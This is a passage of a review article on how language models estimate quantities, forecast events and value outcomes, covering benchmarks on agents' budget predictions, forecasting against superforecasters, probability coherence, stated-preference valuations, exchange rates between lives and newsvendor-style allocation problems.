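3. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 500 questions and a 90% level, 0.9 × 501 = 450.9, so take the 451st.
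4. Subtract that number from the lower end of every new range and add it to the upper end.

If the 451st number is 2, in powers of ten, a new range of 10³ to 10⁵ widens to 10¹ to 10⁷. If the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, its own number is equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, so it has at least a 90% chance of landing no higher than the 451st.

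The correction brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. Averaged over the models, it also lowered the Winkler score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. It worked by widening every range by the same amount, so it added no information about which questions were hard. A builder with records of 500 past jobs could use it on the next similar job, but would lose the coverage guarantee on a new type of building.

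### Agents that underestimate what they still need

An agent, a model that takes a series of actions with tools, uses money and computing time as it works, so it would be useful to know early whether a task will exceed its budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict this, using five newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They recorded each agent doing a task without a budget limit, then replayed the recording and stopped at every turn. At each stop, they asked the same agent to estimate a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible within the limit. Because the run was already complete, they knew the right answer.

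The table gives the share of ranges that contained the true remaining amount, in runs that succeeded.

| Task | What the agent had to estimate | Worst agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software | Tokens | 6.5% (Qwen3) | 44.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| Answering questions by searching | Tokens | 0% (Qwen3) | 36.5% (Sonnet) |
| Box-pushing puzzles | Tokens | 8.8% (Gemini) | 46.4% (Opus) |
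| Running a warehouse | Money, time and storage | 17.3% (Sonnet, Qwen3) | 50.2% (Gemini) |

The estimated ranges were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of agent and task, and at every stage of the run. Models that were weaker on a task were more optimistic about it.

Skill at a task correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with skill at predicting the resources it would use. In the search task, Opus succeeded more often than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but its predicted ranges contained the true value less often (23.1% against 36.5%). In the warehouse task, Lin and colleagues also tested a rule-based baseline that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. The agents usually beat it at predicting storage space, but the results for money were mixed, so the baseline is probably a sensible starting point for forecasting an agent's spending.

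Agents were also slow to recognise failure. In failed runs, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Stopping a run the first time the agent called the task impossible would still have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

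Training improved some results more than others. On the puzzles, a small Qwen model's accuracy at saying whether a task was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but the share of its ranges that contained the true value rose only from 10.5% to 47%. For warehouse costs, that share was higher, at 78.5% after training. Models trained to estimate on one task kept only 17–36% of their score when they switched to another.

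### Forecasts of real events

Questions about future events have an advantage over quiz questions because no model can have memorised the answers. Tests on past events are less reliable. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tests by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that one system scored slightly better than expert forecasters on questions that had already been resolved, but that its web searches had found some leaked information about the outcomes.

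By December 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. One source of evidence is ForecastBench, which draws its questions from data series such as share prices and from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past tournaments, led models by 0.017 Brier points. It extrapolated that models would catch up in November.

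In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from Cassi AI at the top. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and people and models answered different questions, which the comparison adjusts for statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving models with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the institute also lists the age of the data as a caveat.

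Metaculus compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions in the same season. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals and, separately, those of the ten best bots. The bots' score is negative when the professionals do better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03. In Metaculus's analysis of spring 2026 they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters that summer were still human. Combining all 274 bots instead of the best ten gave a worse score of −12.08.

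Twenty-one of the spring questions required a probability distribution over a number rather than a yes or no. The bots outscored the professionals on these by 3.47 points. The sample is too small to settle anything, but the result is a reason not to assume that FermiEval's results for cheap older models hold for the best systems of 2026, which search for evidence and combine many forecasts.

AI systems came first, second and fifth in the open Metaculus Cup in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also reports that one company's $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi had grown by 6% since June, and that a developer at another company had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. These profits show that some systems, or their owners, found mispriced bets. But losing bettors rarely make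 the news, so the profits are weak evidence of how well the typical system forecasts.

A harder test is whether a forecaster can improve on the market price. ForecastBench gives entrants the price along with each market question, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

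Dominus also looked at the ordinary models that ForecastBench runs for comparison, on a scale where answering 50% to everything earns 50 points. Without the price, they scored only 51.5. With it, they scored 68.1, but repeating the price unchanged would have earned about 70.9, so these models would have done better if their forecasts had been closer to the price.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

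de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build them. Keeping to the rule across separate questions is harder, because a model that answers one question usually has no access to its answers to the others.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026 and added related questions, such as the opposite of each event. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should total 100%, but the mean squared gap was 0.047, equivalent to missing the total by about 22 percentage points. A decision-maker could get quite different advice by asking whether a project will be late instead of whether it will finish on time.

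Averaging ten runs of each forecast cut such contradictions by about 42%. If they had been only random noise, averaging should have removed at least two-thirds, so a good part of them is systematic. Adjusting the forecasts to the nearest consistent set necessarily removes all the contradictions, but it improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and revise the whole group together, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the various measures of inconsistency by 82–90%. When they withheld the reasoning, the gain in accuracy fell to 2.7%.

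A standard recalibration, which stretches or shrinks every probability by the same formula, made the GPT-5.1 system's forecasts slightly less accurate. This suggests that the system was not overconfident in a consistent way that the formula could correct, unlike the models that wrote FermiEval's ranges.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures contradictions in a model's probability estimates by the profit a bettor could make from them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. In the paper's example, a model put the chance that a share's return would fall in one band at 0.4000, in the next band at 0.3833, and in the two bands combined at 0.8167, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a bet on each separate band and sold a third of a bet on the combination would gain (0.8167 − 0.7833) / 3, or about 0.011,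 whatever the return.

Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The contradictions between GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts grew when the prompt named the company, and grew further when it also included a news headline. Irrelevant details could increase the contradictions tenfold.

### Favourite digits and round numbers

When a model has little information to base an estimate on, the estimate may reflect which numbers the model tends to write. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that when asked for random numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini favoured 47 and 57, followed by 42 and 73. People similarly favour numbers containing a 7 and avoid multiples of ten, which don't look random. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) attributes models' avoidance of round numbers to instruction tuning, because models with only the initial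 training on text don't avoid them.

Models show the opposite habit in financial advice, where they favor multiples of 5. *One Size Fits None* (2026) examined the percentages that models recommended putting into different investments. Without web search, 89–100% of them were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected if every whole number were equally likely. Requiring web search lowered the share to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family, but only from 100% to 96% for GPT-4o.

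That 20% is a strange standard, because human advisers use round percentages too, and rounding to the nearest 5 moves a share by at most 2.5 percentage points. Rounding matters more for small shares, since 2% has to become either 0% or 5%. Readers also can't tell from a round number whether the model rounded a calculated figure or just wrote one that looked normal.

Rounding can push a number up or down, but a preference for small digits pushes it down. In many real collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on tasks in which every digit was correct equally often. The models wrote small digits too often, and their wrong answers also favored small digits. The paper links this preference to the uneven frequency of digits in training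 text. This doesn't show that current models' cost estimates are too low, because an estimate's size depends far more on how many digits it has than on which digits they are.

### From questions with answers to questions without

A model's good record on questions that someone can check is evidence about its accuracy on other questions of the same kind, meaning questions that are exchangeable with the checked ones. A question about the tenth school in a series of similar schools may meet that condition. But an allocation decision usually requires an estimate of what would happen if the money went to one use rather than another. Only one of those outcomes occurs, so nobody learns how many people the rejected programme would have helped.

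Models that do well at ordinary forecasting may not do as well on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse. Even a good conditional forecast may not show causation. For example, if voters change the government because the economy is failing, a bad economy will tend to follow the change without being caused by it. Researchers at the institute are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes.

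Forecasts that are accurate on average can still keep missing in the same direction on a particular subject. Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, during the year. In November, Alpöge used Claude to produce a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. One surprise at 5% doesn't prove bias, and some experts treat the whole run of misses as a single piece of bad luck, since AI capabilities tend to rise together. Others suspect the usual forecasting method, which starts from how often things happened in the past and may fail when the pace changes.

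Checking for contradictions is useful even when the outcomes never become known. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, models with more coherent probabilities were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work with a similar result. So if two models value a list of projects and one contradicts itself far more often, there is reason to trust that model less. Coherence alone is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly coherent.

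## Valuations that have no answer key

A cleaner river has no market price because households don't buy clean rivers, and no later event reveals what the clean-up was worth. Economists still need a figure to judge whether the clean-up justifies a tax, and they often get one by asking people how they would vote or what they would pay, answers known as stated preferences. Over several decades, economists have worked out how to judge these answers without knowing the true value, and Alexander and Kling argue that the same methods suit language models.

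### Tests that need no true value

The most useful tests check whether answers change as economic theory predicts. Fewer people should vote for a policy as its cost rises, and richer households should be willing to pay more. The scope test checks whether a larger benefit is valued at least as highly as a smaller one it contains. Economists call agreement with such predictions theoretical validity.

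Convergent validity is agreement between different ways of measuring the same value. If a household votes for a $3,000 tax but says it would pay at most $800, at least one answer is wrong. Criterion validity is agreement with a measure closer to the truth, usually what people do with real money. Because a model never pays, Alexander and Kling suggest checking instead whether its stated values match its actions.

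Tests of whether valuations are consistent with economic theory apply to models as they do to people, and they become stricter when the model is an adviser. A person who would pay less for a policy that delivers strictly more may be confused, but an adviser who recommends this to a household is making a mistake. Alexander and Kling therefore had models advise a household instead of answering as one.

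### A vote on clean water

They used a 2023 survey in which households in three American river basins voted on policies to improve water quality, each funded by a yearly tax for five years. One policy raised every area by one level on a six-level scale. A second raised the worst areas to Level 3, and a third raised them to the better Level 2, so it delivered everything the second did and more. Each policy covered the household's own watershed, a watershed of the same size elsewhere, or the whole region, which is about 25 times as large and includes the home watershed.

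Six models voted on these nine combinations at ten tax levels, from $20 to $3,000, and three household incomes. Each model voted ten times on each case, for 2,700 votes per model and 16,200 in all. Alexander and Kling defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half of its votes were yes.

In the first round, where the household's income was $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Price affected how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o voted when the watershed was elsewhere, but hardly at all when it was the household's own. Of the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at $3,000, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time.

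A model that votes yes at every price hasn't revealed how much it values clean water, but poor judgement isn't the only possible reason. The prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", and Alexander and Kling have not yet tried the reverse order. Although many models lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas, a lean towards "yes", or towards the last option, could produce a yes vote at every price here, however the model judged the policy. When the researchers instead asked for the highest acceptable tax at an income of $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. Haiku could therefore name a limit, and something about the voting format probably hid it.

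Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test of theory that Alexander and Kling could score, which excluded comparisons in which a model still voted for both policies at $3,000. Most of the tests were easy for the other models too. No model valued the watershed elsewhere above the local one in 33 comparisons, and willingness to pay never fell as income rose in 69 comparisons. The hardest test was whether a model valued the whole region at least as much as the local watershed inside it. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region lower in five of eight comparisons.

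The table gives estimates from curves fitted to the votes, in dollars per year, for the one-level improvement at an income of $75,000.

| | Own watershed | Watershed elsewhere | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2023 survey | 316 | 165 | 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,155 | 462 | 1,463 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,623 | 925 | 2,066 |

Both models valued the whole region only about 27% more than a watershed one twenty-fifth its size. People valued the region no more than the watershed, within the margin of error. This may be reasonable, since people care most about water near home, but it shows how easy the scope test is to pass, because the larger good only has to be worth at least as much as the smaller one.

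Across all nine combinations, Sonnet 5's valuations averaged about four times the human means and Terra's about six times. A 10% higher income raised the models' valuations by roughly 10–22%, while studies of people usually find a rise well below 10%.

The human figures are also only estimates. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) notes that people state higher values in such surveys than their real choices support. If that happened in the water survey, the models were even further above the true values than the comparison suggests.

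### The price of a user's comfort

An assistant that manages appointments has to put a price on its user's time, usually without asking. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models accept or refuse offers on a user's behalf, such as a refund for waiting an extra hour. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and defined a model's price as the amount it accepted half the time.

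Gemini 2.0 Flash priced an hour's wait at €0.20, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet priced it at €11.09. Llama 3.3 accepted an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance for about €1 and GPT-4o for about €149, while Mixtral refused it even for €1,000. People would disagree about these prices too, so the spread between models isn't an error in itself. A price that changes when the same request is made in another language is harder to defend. This table shows the price of an hour's wait in euros.

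| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues found that the prices don't follow the cost of living, as they might if a model treated the language as a clue to where the user lives. The models they tested are all old now, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones are steadier.

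Every model also refused or undervalued free money in at least one scenario, for example €1,000 for no waiting time. When asked why, models often called such offers suspicious, which is also why people turn down free money. In some scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama tended to refuse exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 after accepting smaller sums, which is harder to justify. When models reasoned before answering, both tendencies were greatly reduced, and the value they placed on the user's time was generally lower.

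Prices can also be worked out from choices in which nobody mentions a valuation. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between 240 pairs of hotel rooms for a user. They then estimated how much each feature and each extra Hong Kong dollar affected the choice:

willingness to pay for a feature = effect of the feature / effect of one dollar on the price

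Guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel valued access to the hotel club at HK$437. Gemini 3.1 Pro valued it at HK$849, GPT-4o at HK$1,349 and Llama 3.3 at HK$1,874, yet all three valued a harbour view below the guests' HK$771. The prompt described the club at some length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues cut that description, Llama's valuation fell to HK$864. Part of that fall is reasonable, since breakfast has some value, but hotels may be able to raise what an assistant pays by writing more about a feature.

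When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, the value of the club implied by Gemini's choices rose to HK$92,562, although no room cost more than HK$3,200. The choices may still be reasonable, because a traveller who isn't paying has little reason to care about the price. The formula divides by sensitivity to price, so a sensitivity close to zero produces a very large value.

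### Amounts that make little difference

A valuation should usually respond to how much is at stake. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They fitted the strength of the ratings with the curve

rating = β × amount^ρ

where β sets the overall height and ρ sets how fast the rating grows. If ρ is 1, ten times the money gets ten times the rating. If ρ is 0.2, it gets only 1.6 times the rating, because 10^0.2 ≈ 1.6.

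In nine chat models that rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The standard estimate for people, based on their choices, is 0.88. But when GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the amounts in a single prompt, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Economists accept diminishing sensitivity as reasonable, since a second £10 can matter less than the first. The mistake is valuing the same sum differently depending on whether other sums appear in the prompt. Someone who has a model score funding proposals one at a time might therefore get scores that barely separate large benefits from small ones. Marks and Vollberg didn't test this, but scoring a few proposals together would be an easy check.

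Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. People usually give losses more weight than gains when they choose. When the models chose between gambles and certain sums, their stronger response to gains largely disappeared, and their ratings didn't reliably explain those choices better than the amounts of money did. A model's rating of how an outcome would feel is therefore a poor guide to what it will choose.

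Models also respond to changes in amount that should have no effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged. Yet across 10,000 games, with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, the multiplier changed how often the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. People also respond to the size of the stakes, but here only the units changed. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more after being told they were selfish than after being told they were cooperative.

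### Exchange rates between lives

The most disputed valuations of this kind concern human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". From many such choices they estimated a utility, or score, for each outcome. For each country they then fitted

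U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives at which their scores are equal. They reported that GPT-4o would give up roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives for the life of 1 atheist. Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, summarised the study as showing that GPT-4o values Nigerian lives at about 20 times American ones.

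The formula helps explain why the ratios are so large. If two countries have the same a and their b values differ by d, the exchange rate is e^(d/a). When d = 2.3, the rate is about 10 if a = 1 and about 100 if a = 0.5. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives therefore produces extreme exchange rates from a modest preference for one country. Weak sensitivity to amounts, which Marks and Vollberg found in ratings of money, could account for much of a ten-to-one ratio.

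Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Randomness, Not Representation* that GPT-4o could not rate the lives as equal. They had GPT-4o compare the same countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair. When they removed that option, its answers produced a ranking of countries. Their test doesn't recalculate the exchange rates, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, but it shows that the ranking depended on a forced choice.

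Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a model that always picked "A" as indifferent, which made its other choices easier to predict. GPT-4o's utilities also stayed similar across seven languages, several rewordings and different labels for the options. But the model could not decline to choose in any of those variations. Their better reply is that a model may deny a preference when asked outright and still show one across many choices.

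A preference that appears only when a model is forced to choose does no harm if the model can answer "treat them equally" and someone acts on that answer, but it determines who benefits if the software accepts only "A" or "B".

Forced choices appear to mix real leanings with arbitrary ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank values such as privacy and truthfulness, and allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers. The models gave these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. The remaining preferences better predicted the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the relationship mostly disappeared.

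In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a test similar to a scope test to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes. A better version should never be chosen less often than a worse one. On average, 59.5% of the seven-version series met this condition, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could recognise the improvement.

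The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series, and most series did rise overall. But Mazeika and colleagues had reported that larger models have more coherent preferences, and Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern. Reasoning helped more than size, raising GPT-5.4's pass rate from 41.3% to 58.6%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 74.3%.

### Coherent answers that may still be wrong

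Even a coherent ranking may not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found that a ranking fitted to a model's choices predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting, across seven models and four kinds of outcome, including saving the lives of people from different countries and religions. The researchers then told the models that if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

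*Value Leakage* (2026), by contrast, found that how persistently models worked at a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Neither result settles what happens in an allocation, where the whole task is to choose a recipient and effort matters little.

Agreement with people is another partial check. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broad sample of Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can pass this test just by picking the more popular option. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it matches a person's choice 70% of the time, while two people picked at random agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that correctly predicts what most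 people prefer can still misjudge how much they would pay for it.

Passing a consistency test doesn't show that a model used the details of the question. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass their tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance. A model that recommended paying up to 2% of income for the local watershed, 1% for a non-local one and 2.5% for the whole region would pass the tests on price, distance, region and income without using any information about the state of the rivers. Sonnet 5 and Terra both passed every test that the researchers could score, yet Terra's value for the non-local watershed was twice Sonnet 5's. The two figures can't both be right for the same household, and the tests give no reason to prefer either.

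## Allocation problems with a calculable best answer

Some allocation problems specify the costs, odds and goal precisely enough for researchers to calculate the best decision. They can then measure how far a model's decision is from the best one and how much worse the results are.

### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor decides each morning how many papers to buy, before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless the next day. If each paper costs c and sells for p, buying one too few loses the profit on a sale, p − c (the underage cost), and buying one too many wastes the purchase price, c (the overage cost).

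To find the best order, suppose the vendor has already ordered q copies and considers one more. Let F(q) be the chance that demand is q or less. The extra copy then sells with probability 1 − F(q) and goes to waste with probability F(q), so it is worth buying as long as

(1 − F(q)) × (p − c) > F(q) × c

The two sides become equal at the best order, q*, where

F(q*) = (p − c) / ((p − c) + c) = underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost)

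The vendor should keep adding copies until the chance that the stock covers all demand reaches this ratio, known as the critical fractile.

Suppose the price is 12 and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 300. Then F(q) = q/300, and average demand is 150. Expected sales are q − q²/600, so expected profit is 12(q − q²/600) − cq.

| Cost per copy | Critical fractile | Best order | Expected profit at the best order | Expected profit at an order of 150 |
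|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 225 | 1,012.5 | 900 |
| 9 | 3/12 = 0.25 | 75 | 112.5 | 0 |

Rearranging the profit formula shows that an order of q copies earns (q − q*)²/50 less than the best order, q*. Ordering the average demand therefore reduces profit by 112.5 whether copies are cheap or expensive, which is a ninth of the possible profit when they are cheap and all of it when they are expensive. Small errors have little effect, and an order 15 copies away from the best one loses only 4.5.

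### Orders that barely respond to cost

People tend to order too little when copies are cheap and too much when they are expensive. Their orders usually fall between the best order and the average demand, which researchers call the pull to centre. It resembles anchoring, as if people started from the average and adjusted too little.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, December 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the problem. All three were already old when the paper appeared. The price was 12, the cost was 3 or 9, and demand ranged from 1 to 300. Each model ordered for 15 rounds and learned the demand and its profit after each. The researchers repeated this ten times and also tried two other patterns of demand, a bell curve centred on about 150 and a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of high values. The table gives the average orders. The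 human figures, which the paper uses for comparison, come from an experiment published in 2000.

| | Uniform, cost 3 | Uniform, cost 9 | Bell curve, cost 3 | Bell curve, cost 9 | Lognormal, cost 3 | Lognormal, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | 184 | 117 | 165 | 135 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 181 | 176 | 168 | 164 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 170 | 158 | 166 | 139 |
| Llama 8B | 148 | 158 | 154 | 154 | 145 | 147 |
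| People | 177 | 134 | | | | |

With uniform demand, the best order falls by 150 copies when the cost triples. People cut their orders by 43 copies and the two GPT models by only 7, while Llama ordered slightly more. A pull towards average demand can't fully explain this, because at the higher cost all three models ordered more than the average, when the best order was far below it. It looks more as if the models settled on a number and mostly ignored the cost. At a cost of 9, a vendor who always ordered 175 copies would expect to lose about 88 a round, while one who ordered 134, the human average, would expect to make 43.

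The errors were smaller with the other two patterns of demand, mainly because the best orders were closer to what the models would have ordered anyway. So GPT-4's order of 168, when the best was 165, isn't much evidence of skill. GPT-4o did respond to cost when demand was lognormal and came within 4 copies of the best order at both costs.

Newer models show the same weakness. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) used 1,320 problems in which unsold stock carries over to the next period and deliveries may arrive late or never. They set the costs so that the critical fractile was 0.50, 0.80 or 0.95, then counted how often a period ended with stock left over. As the fractile increased, Gemini 3 Flash's share of such periods rose from 73.6% to 75.2% to 76.4%, while a standard ordering formula's share rose from 47.0% to 59.7% on the same problems. Delivery delays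 prevent any method from matching the critical fractile exactly, but the formula's increase was more than four times the model's.

Gemini still earned more than the formula overall, averaging 0.494 against 0.445 on a scale where 1 means meeting all demand with nothing left over. It detected trends and lost deliveries, which the formula doesn't account for. When demand followed a stable pattern and deliveries were reliable, the formula scored higher, 0.802 to 0.653. A model that weighs the two costs poorly can therefore still outperform the formula when conditions change.

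Not every study finds the bias. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models given a newsvendor task without special instructions consistently ordered close to the best quantity, while people's orders varied widely.

### Framing and recent demand

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured the pull towards average demand with an anchor factor, α, defined by

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

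An α of 0 means the model ordered the best quantity, and an α of 1 means it ordered the average. In the example with a cost of 3, an order of 195 gives an α of 0.4.

The experiment tested five models over 20 rounds each in August 2025. When copies were cheap, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring, GPT-4.1 had an α of about 0.4, Qwen2.5 72B about 0.7 and GPT-4o about 1. DeepSeek-V3 reached 1.375, so it ordered less than average demand when it should have ordered more. By the same formula, GPT-4o's average order of 176 in Liu and colleagues' experiment gives an α of about 0.66. The difference between GPT-4o's two results suggests that the task's setup matters a good deal.

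Zhao and colleagues tested for a framing effect by telling the models either to maximise profit or to minimise the shortfall from the profit they could have made with perfect foresight, which are equivalent goals. The models did not reverse their ordering behaviour when the wording changed, whereas several models in Bini and colleagues' experiments reversed their choices between gambles. Qwen's α was 0.70 with one wording and 0.74 with the other, and prompting it to think more deliberately lowered both to about 0.25.

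The two newsvendor studies differ on whether models chase demand, meaning that they move their orders towards the latest demand, more than people do. In these tasks each round's demand is independent of the last and the models know its distribution, so the previous round's demand is no reason to change the next order. Liu and colleagues found that after the largest misses under uniform demand, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their orders towards the latest demand in 83–100% of cases, while people did so in 17–38% and usually left the order unchanged. Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation between each order and the previous demand, and found that models chased demand less than people do.

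Part of the disagreement may arise because Liu and colleagues recorded the direction of each change in order size, however small. By this measure, a model that varies its order at random will often appear to chase demand, because an unusually high order is likely to exceed demand and the next order is likely to be lower anyway.

*AIM-Bench* also includes the beer game, in which four firms in a supply chain each order from the next. Small changes in customers' purchases tend to cause large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best of the five models on the newsvendor problem but produced the largest swings here, with orders up to 28.6 times as variable as the demand they were meant to meet. Doing well on single orders therefore doesn't show that a model can manage a supply chain. In one comparison, giving the firms information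 about one another reduced the variability of Qwen's orders from 13.8 to 4.5 times that of demand.

### Six problems and one budget

A newsvendor decides how much of one product to buy. Dividing a fixed budget among several uses is harder, because giving more to one leaves less for the others. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how models divide a budget for their own reasoning. Each contest had six problems to solve under one shared budget: three easy, two medium and one hard. There were 50 contests each in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles. In one setting, the model wrote a single long answer, and the budget limited its length in tokens. In the other, the model worked as an agent with tools, and the budget limited the number of actions. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit.

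To find out what a better division could achieve, Wang and colleagues also ran each model on every problem alone, five times at each of several budget levels. This gave an estimate of pᵢ(b), the chance that the model solves problem i with budget b. They then chose the six budgets that maximise

p₁(b₁) + p₂(b₂) + … + p₆(b₆), subject to b₁ + b₂ + … + b₆ ≤ B

where B is the shared budget and any problem may get nothing. The table compares this division with what the models achieved on programming problems with tools, in average problems solved out of six.

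| Model | Solved, 20% budget | Best division, 20% budget | Solved, 80% budget | Best division, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |

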